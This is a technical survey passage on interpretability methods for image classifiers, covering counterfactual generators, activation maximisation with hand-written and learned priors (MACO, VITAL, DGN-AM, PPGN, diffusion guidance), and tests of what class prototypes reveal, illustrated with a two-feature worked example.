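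An experiment on faces in the 2019 paper gives an idea of how common such changes are. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on data in which every smiling person was male and another on balanced data. When the generator removed a smile, the apparent gender changed in 35% of images for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. The 8% is a rough estimate of how often the generator, or the network that judged gender, introduces a change that the classifier did not require. When the generator added a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%.

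Online workers rarely noticed the bias. They were asked whether only the smile or both smile and gender were changing, and for the biased classifier they chose both in only 12.5% of cases. The paper counts "smile" as the correct answer even here, so its reported accuracy of 87.5% is the share of cases in which workers missed the bias. They might have found it more easily if they had also seen the balanced classifier's images, but someone checking a real classifier would not have those.

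The choice of images to compare can hide unnecessary changes or add to them. Progressive Exaggeration's difference map subtracts the most negative generated image from the most positive one, so the map does not show when a pacemaker in the original is missing from both. ABELE shows the counterexemplar beside the original photograph, so the decoder's errors look like part of the explanation. Also showing the decoder's reconstruction of the original would help doctors recognise these errors, provided the classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the original.

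In the study with radiology residents, 17 responses to the gradual video mentioned changes in density, brightness settings or other properties unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses these properties as shortcuts. The generator may equally have introduced the changes, since 17 responses to the CycleGAN videos, which do not depend on the classifier, also mentioned such changes. One could test this by changing only the density of the original X-ray and querying the classifier again.

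## Activation maximisation with norm and smoothness priors

ABELE and Progressive Exaggeration start from a particular image, but activation maximisation needs only a class. Maximising the class score alone tends to produce something like television static, so most work on the method has gone into priors.

### From single units to ImageNet classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what individual units deep inside a network compute. Their networks had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. For a unit with activation $h(x)$, they looked for

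$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x).$$

The norm $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a fixed norm, the search might never end, because multiplying every pixel value by ten can multiply the activation by ten.

Erhan and colleagues began with random pixels, took a small step along the gradient, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and repeated this until the activation hardly rose. The activation could have many peaks, yet most of the nine random starts for a unit ended in roughly the same pattern. Some of the patterns from the digit networks looked a little like digits. With 20 × 20 patches, however, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked before because the smaller images were so simple.

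Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

$$\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

$S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. One step of gradient ascent, with step size $\eta$, is then

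$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\big(\nabla S_c(x) - 2\lambda x\big) = (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,x + \eta\,\nabla S_c(x).$$

Each step shrinks all the pixel values slightly towards zero and adds a change that raises the logit. Zero represents the average training image, because the network receives photographs with that average subtracted. Simonyan and colleagues started the search at zero and added the average back at the end. The resulting images contained recognisable pieces of each class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and a single image often combined several aspects of a class.

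Other researchers have started from random noise or from the average image with a little noise added, and have stopped after a set number of steps or at a set level of confidence. These choices are independent of the classifier but can change the resulting image. For example, a search that starts from a photograph of a school bus may end with an image that still looks like the bus but that the classifier labels "ostrich". *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) cites this example from earlier work.

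### A classifier with two features

We can work out the exact effect of the norm prior by hand if an image consists of only two numbers, $x_1$ for the crest and $x_2$ for the beak. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A with mean (1, 1) and B with mean (−1, 1). Within each class, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the two numbers vary independently with variance 1. On average, the classes differ only in their crests.

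The best possible classifier compares an image's squared distances to the two means. The beak adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out, which leaves a logit of $2x_1$ for class A. With the norm prior, the search maximises

$$2x_1 - \lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2),$$

and setting the derivatives to zero gives $x_1 = 1/\lambda$ and $x_2 = 0$.

With $\lambda = 1$, the class prototype is (1, 0), although the class mean is (1, 1). The prototype has the crest, which separates the classes, but not the beak they share, because the beak adds to the norm without raising the score. The search removes the beak even when it starts with one. With a step size of 0.25, it moves from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.125) towards (1, 0).

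The crest matches the class mean only because of the choice of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the prototype is (2, 0), whose crest is twice the class average. Erhan and colleagues' method, with the norm fixed at that of the class mean, would give (1.41, 0). The beak is absent at every setting. The classifier gives (1, 0) and (1, 1) the same logit, but someone who saw only these prototypes might conclude that birds of class A have no beaks, or that the classifier would reject a bird with one.

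The calculation also explains why norm-prior images of real classes are mostly grey. At any peak, the pull of the score and the pull of the penalty cancel, so

$$x^* = \frac{\nabla S_c(x^*)}{2\lambda}.$$

*Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) points out this relation, up to a factor of two. A pixel departs from the average only as far as the logit responds to it. Convolutional networks generally respond strongly to edges and weakly to plain areas, so plain areas stay close to the average, which looks grey. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour at strategic places. The grey areas show where the logit is insensitive to small changes in that image, but we can learn little from them about what surrounds the object in real photographs.

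### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a softmax probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The gradient of the log-probability contains both effects:

$$\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c)\,\nabla z_c - \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \,\nabla z_j$$

The first term adds evidence for class $c$, and the second removes evidence for its rivals, especially the most probable ones. When Simonyan and colleagues maximised the probability itself, the results were "not visually prominent". This may be partly because the gradient of $p_c$ is $p_c$ times the expression above, so if a network with 1,000 classes starts with a probability of about 0.001, the first steps are tiny. Montavon and colleagues maximise the logarithm, which removes the factor of $p_c$.

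Maximising the softmax output instead of the logit also has an advantage, because it gives more selective images. According to Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. The impala logit may even be higher. Such an image shows what raises the hartebeest logit but not what makes the network choose a hartebeest over an impala.

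The two-feature example also shows that a logit-based prototype can depend on something that never affects a decision. So far, class A has had a logit of $2x_1$ and class B a logit of 0. Another network might give A a logit of $x_1 + x_2$ and B a logit of $-x_1 + x_2$. The difference is still $2x_1$, so both networks assign the same probabilities to every possible image. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the second network's logit-based prototype is (0.5, 0.5), which has a beak. Maximising the log-probability instead gives about (0.34, 0) for both networks.

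### What a high score alone permits

Without a prior, the two-feature classifier has no best image, because a larger crest always scores higher and the beak can have any value. The classifier gives an image at (10, −50) a probability of more than 99.9999% for class A, although neither class contains anything like it. A classifier only has to divide the training images correctly, but it also assigns labels to the large regions that contain no training images.

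Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, explored these regions in real networks. They mutated images at random and kept the highest-scoring image for each class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced unrecognisable images that a handwritten-digit network classified as each of the digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool by mutating individual pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When they generated images from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with confidence reaching 99.99%.

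Many of the patterned images did contain something from their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. As in the two-feature example, the search found features that set the class apart and left out the rest of the object. It also repeated those features. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised it. They infer that such networks tend to learn parts and textures instead of the overall structure of objects.

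Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the patterned images, though the network that had not guided the search was usually less confident. Nguyen and colleagues also added such images to the training data as a separate class. For ImageNet, median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

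Adding a prior to the gradient search made the images more recognisable and the classifier's confidence slightly lower. The same classifier can give high scores to images found with or without the prior, so the prior largely determines which kind we see. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses one framework to visualise features and generate adversarial examples for convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

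### Priors against noise, fragile patterns and scattered parts

A norm penalty limits extreme pixel values but does nothing about fine noise. Take two rows of six pixels, one with the values 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and the other with 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1. Both have a squared norm of 6, yet the first looks like noise and the second like an edge. Total variation tells them apart by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

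$$TV(x) = \sum_{p \sim q} |x_p - x_q|$$

The sum covers every pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ that lie side by side or one above the other.

The noisy row has a total variation of 10 and the edge has 2. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses this penalty to suppress high-frequency noise and checkerboard artefacts. The penalty is no larger for a sharp edge than for a gradual change between the same two values, so edges survive. Fine stripes and feathers are penalised as much as noise with the same contrast.

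Blurring removes fine noise more directly. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) alternated gradient steps with slight blurs of the image. They could save time by blurring only every few steps, because one larger blur has about the same effect as several small ones. Blurring the image also softens real edges. Blurring the gradient instead lets fine detail build up if successive gradients reinforce it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) weakens this blur as the search proceeds, which lets coarse shapes form before fine detail.

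Starting the search at low resolution works on the same principle. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) measured the benefit on a model of brain activity, targeting the region that responds to faces. When the search began at 64 × 64 pixels and moved up to 256 × 256, the target's activation was 13.33 times the average for other regions, compared with 3.59 times when it began at full resolution. At 64 × 64 pixels, colour and greyscale searches reached almost the same activation (0.343 and 0.339), but the colour search did so partly through fine texture that has little to do with faces.

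Jitter targets fragile patterns, which raise the score only if every pixel is in exactly the right place. At each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a random amount $\tau$ before computing the score, so that the search maximises an average:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big]$$

A wing is still recognisable after a small shift, but shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps black and white. If such a pattern raises the score in one position, it may lower it in the next, so the average gain disappears.

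None of these priors prevents an image of a bell pepper from filling up with scattered pieces, because each piece can be smooth and robust by itself. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) confined part of the search to the centre of the image and got far fewer duplicate fragments. The resulting image often shows a single object, but it would do so even if the classifier gave a higher score to five fragments. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the repetition that this prior removes was a real finding.

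Smoothness priors can also hide features that a classifier relies on. The ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues trained relied on faint traces of JPEG compression, and blurring or jitter would probably have removed those traces from a class prototype. Norm and smoothness priors are still used, however. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, combines a squared-norm penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise features inside a network.

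### MACO and the frequencies of natural images

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to ripples two pixels wide. The Fourier transform gives each wave's magnitude (its strength) and phase (the position of its crests). In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. A 2017 method by Olah and colleagues therefore searches over the waves instead of the pixels and multiplies the broad ones by a larger factor, so that they grow faster. It doesn't limit how strong the fine waves can become.

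*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that this was no longer enough for newer networks. The researchers maximised the logits of a vision transformer to produce ten images for each ImageNet class, then averaged the strength of each wave across the images. The fine waves had far more energy than they do in photographs, an excess the researchers had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

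Their own method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes in advance. It averages the magnitudes of many natural images, such as those in ImageNet, to get $r$, and then searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[S_c\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The transformations $\tau$ take random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and add a little noise. Fel and colleagues searched over the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. If we keep an image's magnitudes and shift its waves, we can destroy or create an object without changing the overall amount of fine detail.

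The constraint replaces both the older norm prior and the older smoothness prior. The sum of squared pixel values depends only on the Fourier magnitudes, so every MACO image has the same norm. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels is also fixed, if opposite edges of the image count as neighbours. Both results follow from standard properties of the Fourier transform, and they explain why MACO needs no $\lambda$.

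The drawback is that every class gets the same magnitudes, so an image of a zebra has no more energy available for stripes than an image of an egg. The search also can't reduce the total energy, so material the class doesn't need may end up in the background. MACO hides some of it with a transparency mask, which shows only where the gradients were strongest during the search. Fel and colleagues also concede that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature.

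### How the priors compare on modern networks

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and with a pixel search, both of which used ten kinds of transformation. They generated images for 500 classes on each of three networks. Two of the scores measure how far the images are from real photographs of the same class. MACO's distance was 19–40% smaller than the Fourier method's on one score and 2–8% smaller on the other. These scores are somewhat biased towards MACO, because its images have a photograph's Fourier magnitudes by design.

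The third score measures how often six other classifiers recognise the images. In all 18 combinations of network and classifier, the classifier recognised more of MACO's images than of the Fourier method's. For ResNetV2, the rates were 82–97% with MACO and 20–64% with the Fourier method. MACO's images evidently contain features that many networks share. But if a network has an unusual weakness, other classifiers would probably fail to recognise an image that shows it, so the image would score poorly.

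Making the images look more natural also lowers their score. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of 5.12. When Fel and colleagues left out the mask, the crops and the noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) measured how often the network assigns the finished image to the intended class. The table gives the results in per cent.

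| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 | 100.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 |

Most of the images from the two older methods failed, although the search had maximised the logit of the intended class. As in the hartebeest example, the search raised other logits even more. MACO's 29.4% on ResNet50 is also far below the 82–97% that Fel and colleagues got from outside classifiers on ResNetV2. The networks and image sizes differed, so MACO's results seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

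VITAL succeeds by changing the objective. It records how strongly each channel of certain layers responds across real photographs of the class. It then sorts these values, sorts the generated image's values, and reduces the squared differences between them. Suppose a channel that detects eyes gives 9, 9, 0 and 0 at four positions in typical photographs. A generated image with eyes everywhere gives 9, 9, 9 and 9, and the two surplus nines produce a large penalty. The method therefore discourages repetition unless the photographs contain it too. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's images.

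These pictures reveal less about the classifier's decision than the accuracy suggests. The basic form of VITAL's loss for classes contains no class score. Changing only the last layer's weights so that the network ignored eyes would leave the loss unchanged, and VITAL would still draw eyes. An optional step weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, which makes the result depend on the later weights too. Görgün and colleagues use this step mainly for units inside the network.

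Another recent method keeps the maximisation and changes how the program stores the image. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build each image from components of many sizes, from a single pixel to the full 224 × 224:

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The search adjusts all the components $P_r$ together. The 1 × 1 component affects all 50,176 pixels, so it changes quickly when their gradients agree and hardly at all when they disagree, as they do for noise. Combined with random shifts and added noise, this method produces coherent scenes from CLIP models. The amplitude of these images falls off with spatial frequency much as it does in photographs.

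When Fort and Whitaker searched for an image to match a target such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the words themselves tended to appear in the picture. They prevented this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight. The pictures look better without the writing, but the correction hides the fact that CLIP responds to written words.

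## Activation maximisation with learned priors

Norm and smoothness priors are hand-written rules that stay the same whatever the images show. A learned prior is a second model, trained on real images, that either estimates how probable an image is or generates images. Learned priors make class prototypes far more realistic, but the realism may come from the second model rather than the classifier.

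### One digit classifier under three priors

Montavon and colleagues searched for class prototypes of MNIST digits in a single classifier, a network with three layers, and changed only the prior. One version used a norm prior, $\lambda\|x - \bar x\|^2$, where $\bar x$ is the average training image of the digit. Another used a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that gives every image a probability:

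$$\log p(x) = \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{w_j^\top x + b_j}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant}$$

Each $w_j$ is a pattern learned from the data, such as a piece of a stroke. Matching the pattern raises an image's probability, while a poor match has almost no effect. The term with $\Sigma$ works like a norm penalty.

The remaining version searched over the codes $z$ of a two-layer decoder, with the penalty $\lambda\|z - \bar z\|^2$, where $\bar z$ is the digit's average code. The classifier labelled the images from every version with full certainty, but only those made with the Boltzmann machine and the decoder were sharp and realistic. The classifier's scores therefore cannot be used to choose the realistic digits over the others.

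Two of these priors also contain information about the digit in question, because the averages $\bar x$ and $\bar z$ come from labelled training images, not from the classifier. If $\lambda$ were large enough, the search would return these averages whatever the classifier had learned.

### The image that a density prior favours

A prior that estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of images, leads to the objective

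$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

Bayes' rule shows what this objective favours. For a class $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(c)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c).$$

The last term, $\log p(c)$, depends only on how common the class is, so it is the same for every image. The search therefore maximises $p(x \mid c)$ to find the most probable image of the class. This holds exactly only if the classifier and the prior are both correct. It also requires using the log-probability rather than the logit, because the difference between them varies from image to image.

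We can now complete the example with two features, in which $x_1$ is the crest and $x_2$ the beak. Class A has mean (1, 1), class B has mean (−1, 1), and the norm prior gave (1, 0) as the prototype of class A. With the exact density as the prior, the objective becomes

$$\log p(A \mid x) + \log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_1 - 1)^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2\right] + \text{constant},$$

which is highest at (1, 1), the class mean. The beak is back, but the classifier had no part in that, since its output does not depend on $x_2$. To see what each model contributes, we can multiply the classifier's term by a weight $\beta$:

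| Weight $\beta$ on the classifier | Prototype of class A |
|---|---|
| 0 (prior alone) | (0, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.55, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) |
| 10 | (1.65, 1) |

The prior alone gives a bird halfway between the two classes. Raising $\beta$ enlarges the crest and leaves the beak unchanged.

### How closely the prior should fit the data

Montavon and colleagues distinguish four cases, which suit different purposes:

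| Prior | What the search finds | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or very coarse | Any image with a high class probability, however unnatural | Exposing extreme behaviour, though the images may be unreadable |
| Slightly too loose, such as one that only favours natural colours | A more natural image that can still reveal odd preferences of the classifier | Finding faults |
| Well fitted | A typical image of the class | Learning about a class that the classifier predicts well |
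| Overfitted to some set of images | Essentially the image that the prior rates as most probable | None when checking a classifier, because it can hide faults |

For someone who wants to learn about a class, a loose prior is the greater risk, because the search may produce an image far from any real member of the class. But using the image this way assumes the classifier is right, so the image can't also be evidence that it is.

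The two-feature example shows how a prior can hide a fault. Suppose a faulty classifier ignores the crest and uses $2x_2$ as its logit for class A, where $x_2$ is the beak feature. Under the norm prior with $\lambda = 1$, its prototype is (0, 1), while the correct classifier's is (1, 0), so the fault is obvious. Suppose instead that the prior has learned only from birds of class A, so its density is a bell curve around (1, 1). If we maximise the log-probability under this prior, the correct classifier gives about (1.17, 1) and the faulty one about (1, 1.17). Both look like ordinary birds of class A. The digit averages in the MNIST comparison could hide a fault in the same way.

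### Searching over a generator's codes

Learning an accurate density for photographs is difficult. A decoder $g$ avoids the problem, because it only has to produce images and never has to say how probable they are. The search then runs over codes:

$$\max_z \; \log p(c \mid g(z)) - \lambda\|z\|^2$$

If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, the log-probability of a code is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$ plus a constant, so penalising $\|z\|^2$ favours probable codes. Montavon and colleagues warn that a probable code may not decode to a probable image.

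For example, suppose each code is a single number and the decoder outputs the square root of its absolute value, with the same sign as the code. The most probable code is 0, which decodes to 0. But the decoder spreads out the codes near 0 so much that outputs near 0 are rare, and the most common outputs are around 0.84 and −0.84.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to ImageNet in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, using a method called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). Their generator reconstructs photographs from the 4,096 activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a classifier almost identical to AlexNet. It was trained to match each original photograph in both pixels and CaffeNet features, and to produce images that a discriminator would classify as real.

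To make a class prototype, DGN-AM adjusts the code's 4,096 numbers by gradient ascent until the generated image gets a high logit for that class. It applies a very small norm penalty to the code and keeps each number between zero and a limit based on that number's values for real photographs. These limits improved the images substantially. They included convincing table lamps, candles and lipsticks, each with a coherent overall shape. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments instead, probably because each number in such a code describes only a small area of the image.

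Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that produced the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between an image's activation and how recognisable it was. Image quality also depends on how similar the classifier is to CaffeNet, which supplied the generator's codes. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, perhaps partly because their greater depth weakened the gradients. Both networks classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than CaffeNet, so a clearer image does not indicate a better classifier.

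### Classes with several typical appearances

Photographs of bell peppers show red, green and yellow ones, alone or in groups, whole or cut open. If red peppers were the most common, a search with an exact density prior could return a red pepper every time, and nobody could tell from the results whether the classifier also accepts green ones. A search with a weaker prior may combine several appearances in one image, with red skin in one corner and green in another.

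*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gives each appearance its own search:

1. It takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and records the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. It reduces these to 50 numbers, and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
3. It divides the map into ten clusters and averages the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each.
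4. It starts activation maximisation from each average.

For bell peppers, this produced single red peppers, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and the outside of a shop. No single image could show all of these clearly. The classifier's first choices for two of the grocery store images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second, understandably, since many real photographs in the class show little except fruit.

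Some of this variety comes from the procedure. The clustering step returns ten groups even if a class has only one typical appearance, and each averaged photograph already supplies colours and a rough layout. The images show that the classifier accepts these appearances, but their number does not indicate how many appearances the classifier distinguishes.

A method can also produce variety by sampling from $p(x \mid c)$ instead of climbing to its peak. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, use steps of the form

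$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has standard deviation $\epsilon_3$. The term with $\epsilon_1$ moves the image towards a generic natural image, the term with $\epsilon_2$ moves it towards the class, and the noise helps it reach other appearances. Activation maximisation without a prior has only the $\epsilon_2$ term. The norm prior corresponds to an $\epsilon_1$ term for a bell curve centred on the average image, with no noise.

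The method needs only the gradient of $\log p(x)$, and a denoising autoencoder can supply it. This network learns to remove random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from images. If $R(x)$ is its output, then for small $\sigma$

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

For example, suppose beak sizes follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1. Given a beak of size 3, the best possible denoiser returns about 2.82. The formula gives −0.18 / 0.1, or about −1.8, close to the exact gradient of −2.

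Applied to pixels, this approach modelled the images poorly and moved slowly between them. The best version, PPGN, applies the steps to the codes of a generator like DGN-AM's and uses the generator and CaffeNet together as the denoiser. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM kept producing close-ups similar to the nine photographs with the highest activation. PPGN's images were more varied and closer to a random selection of cardoon photographs.

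However, PPGN doesn't follow the sampling theory closely. Exact sampling would give the prior and the classifier equal weight and add a matching amount of noise. PPGN instead weights the prior by $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$ and the classifier by $\epsilon_2 = 1$, and adds almost no noise ($\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$). The share of red peppers among PPGN's images therefore need not match their share among real peppers, or among images that the classifier would accept.

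### Diffusion models guided by a classifier

Recent methods use large diffusion models as the prior. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise and a text prompt into an image. It removes the noise deterministically, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. DiG-IN can therefore compute how a classifier's output changes with the starting noise and with the vectors that represent the prompt, and adjust both by gradient ascent. Stable Diffusion's weights stay fixed.

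The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a", followed by the class name. The starting image already shows the class, and most classifiers would probably label it correctly, so maximising one classifier's probability would add little. DiG-IN instead looks for images on which two classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree:

$$\max \; p_f(c \mid x) - p_g(c \mid x)$$

One comparison used a vision transformer trained to resist adversarial examples and an ordinary one. Both usually labelled the starting images correctly. The search kept the objects' shapes but made their surfaces smooth and cartoon-like. As it did so, the ordinary network's confidence fell to zero, while the resistant network's rose. This agrees with other evidence that such training makes networks rely more on shape than on texture.

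DiG-IN compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image. It found that CLIP labels waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". CLIP also gave the label "space bar" to a picture of the words "space bar" against outer space.

Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so it may share some of these confusions. But Augustin and colleagues also found real images on which CLIP made the same mistakes. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set as "steel arch bridge". The real images are much stronger evidence than the generated ones because they do not depend on a generator.

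DiG-IN can only find errors on images that Stable Diffusion can generate. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search further, to prompts made of ordinary words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier's log-probability for the target class guides the choice of words. The user gets a readable prompt as well as an image.

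In one study, 100 online workers compared images from DEXTER and from an earlier method, DiffExplainer, with heatmaps of what the classifier relies on. They more often favoured DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour. This is plausible because DiffExplainer adjusts prompt vectors that need not correspond to words, and a classifier may well respond to a texture that no short phrase describes.

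Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar objection to text prompts and guide a diffusion model directly by a score $s(x)$. They aim to sample images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

The distribution $q(x)$ is the closest to natural images among all distributions with the same average score. The weight $\beta$ is the same as in the two-feature table. If $s(x)$ is a classifier's log-probability for a class and $\beta$ is 1, then $q(x)$ is exactly $p(x \mid c)$ by Bayes' rule. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on internal features of DINOv3, a vision model, rather than on class scores, so its value for class prototypes is still uncertain.

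### Two ways to separate the prior from the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that a more powerful prior increases the risk of misleading pictures. One control is to sample the prior without the classifier. In the two-feature example this gives (0, 1), so the beak appears even without the classifier. A second control is to keep the prior and change the classifier. Asking for class B instead of class A gives (−1, 1), so the crest changes but the beak does not.

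DiG-IN comes closest to running both checks. In the comparison of vision transformers, Augustin and colleagues show plain Stable Diffusion images beside the optimised ones, so readers can see what the classifiers changed. The plain images are especially important because the prompt contains the class name, and without them a reader might attribute everything in the picture to the classifier. They also compare several pairs of classifiers under the same prior.

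Sampling the prior alone is harder with DGN-AM because, as its designers point out, its generator has no natural sampling procedure. The PPGN paper reports a partial version of this control, in which a larger $\epsilon_1$ made the images more generic and less like the class. Montavon and colleagues kept the classifier and changed the prior in their MNIST comparison, which is the reverse of the other control.

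The DGN-AM paper contains the most direct test of how changing the classifier affects the prototypes. It trained three networks, each on 2,000 classes, half containing normal ImageNet photographs and half containing altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and shuffled for one network, recoloured for another and blurred for the third. With the same generator, prototypes of the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred. The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when the classifier's gradients lead to them.

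The test doesn't establish the researchers' further conclusion that the coherent shapes in their other images reflect what ordinary classifiers have learned, and not just the prior. The network in the test had to learn about overall layout because normal and cut-up bramblings belonged to different classes. An ordinary classifier doesn't have to make this distinction, so the coherent shape in its brambling image could still come from the generator.

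Only 2% of ImageNet's school bus photographs show the bus in a standard view, and DGN-AM's prototypes also tended not to show that view. When the researchers moved the standard-view photographs into a separate class and retrained the classifier, the new class's prototypes showed entire buses with wheels and windows. The same happened with terriers and tabby cats, so the generator had already been able to produce whole objects.

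A network trained on a tenth of the data reached only 20.2% accuracy on validation photographs, compared with 57.4% for the normal network. Its prototypes looked worse but were still recognisable, so recognisable prototypes are weak evidence that a classifier works well.

PPGN passed a milder version of the test. When a classifier for 205 scene types replaced the ImageNet classifier, PPGN generated images of alleys and hotel rooms, although its generator had never been trained on those classes.

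Neither control can show that the classifier ignores a feature that stays the same. With the exact density prior, the prototype for the faulty classifier that relies only on beaks is (0, 1.17), while the prior alone gives (0, 1). The beak hardly changes because the prior already supplies nearly all of it. Querying the classifier again with the beak removed from the image would reveal this dependence.

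## Tests of what activation-maximisation images reveal

A class prototype is a single image that the classifier scores highly, but people want to use it to draw conclusions about how the classifier handles photographs in practice. Researchers have tested such conclusions by running the classifier on other images, asking people to predict its responses, and comparing how it processes synthetic and real images.

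### Dumbbells with arms

In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka reported the method's best-known success. They used class prototypes to check whether a network had learned the right features. A fork, for example, should have a handle and two to four tines, whatever its colour. The prototypes for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

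The search started from random noise and used a prior that favoured the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This prior could not have produced arms by itself, so they almost certainly came from the classifier. The images are therefore good evidence that something arm-like raises this network's score for "dumbbell".

The dumbbell images are much weaker evidence that arms change the network's decisions. An arm might raise the scores for "dumbbell" and "barbell" equally, which would not affect the choice between them. One test would be to paint the arms out of photographs of people holding dumbbells and run the network again. Painting out an equally large piece of background would serve as a control, since any edit might lower the score. Photographs of arms without dumbbells would test whether the network labels them as dumbbells. It could make that mistake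 without missing dumbbells lying on the floor, or miss those without making that mistake. The blog post reports none of these tests, only the images and a guess about the training data.

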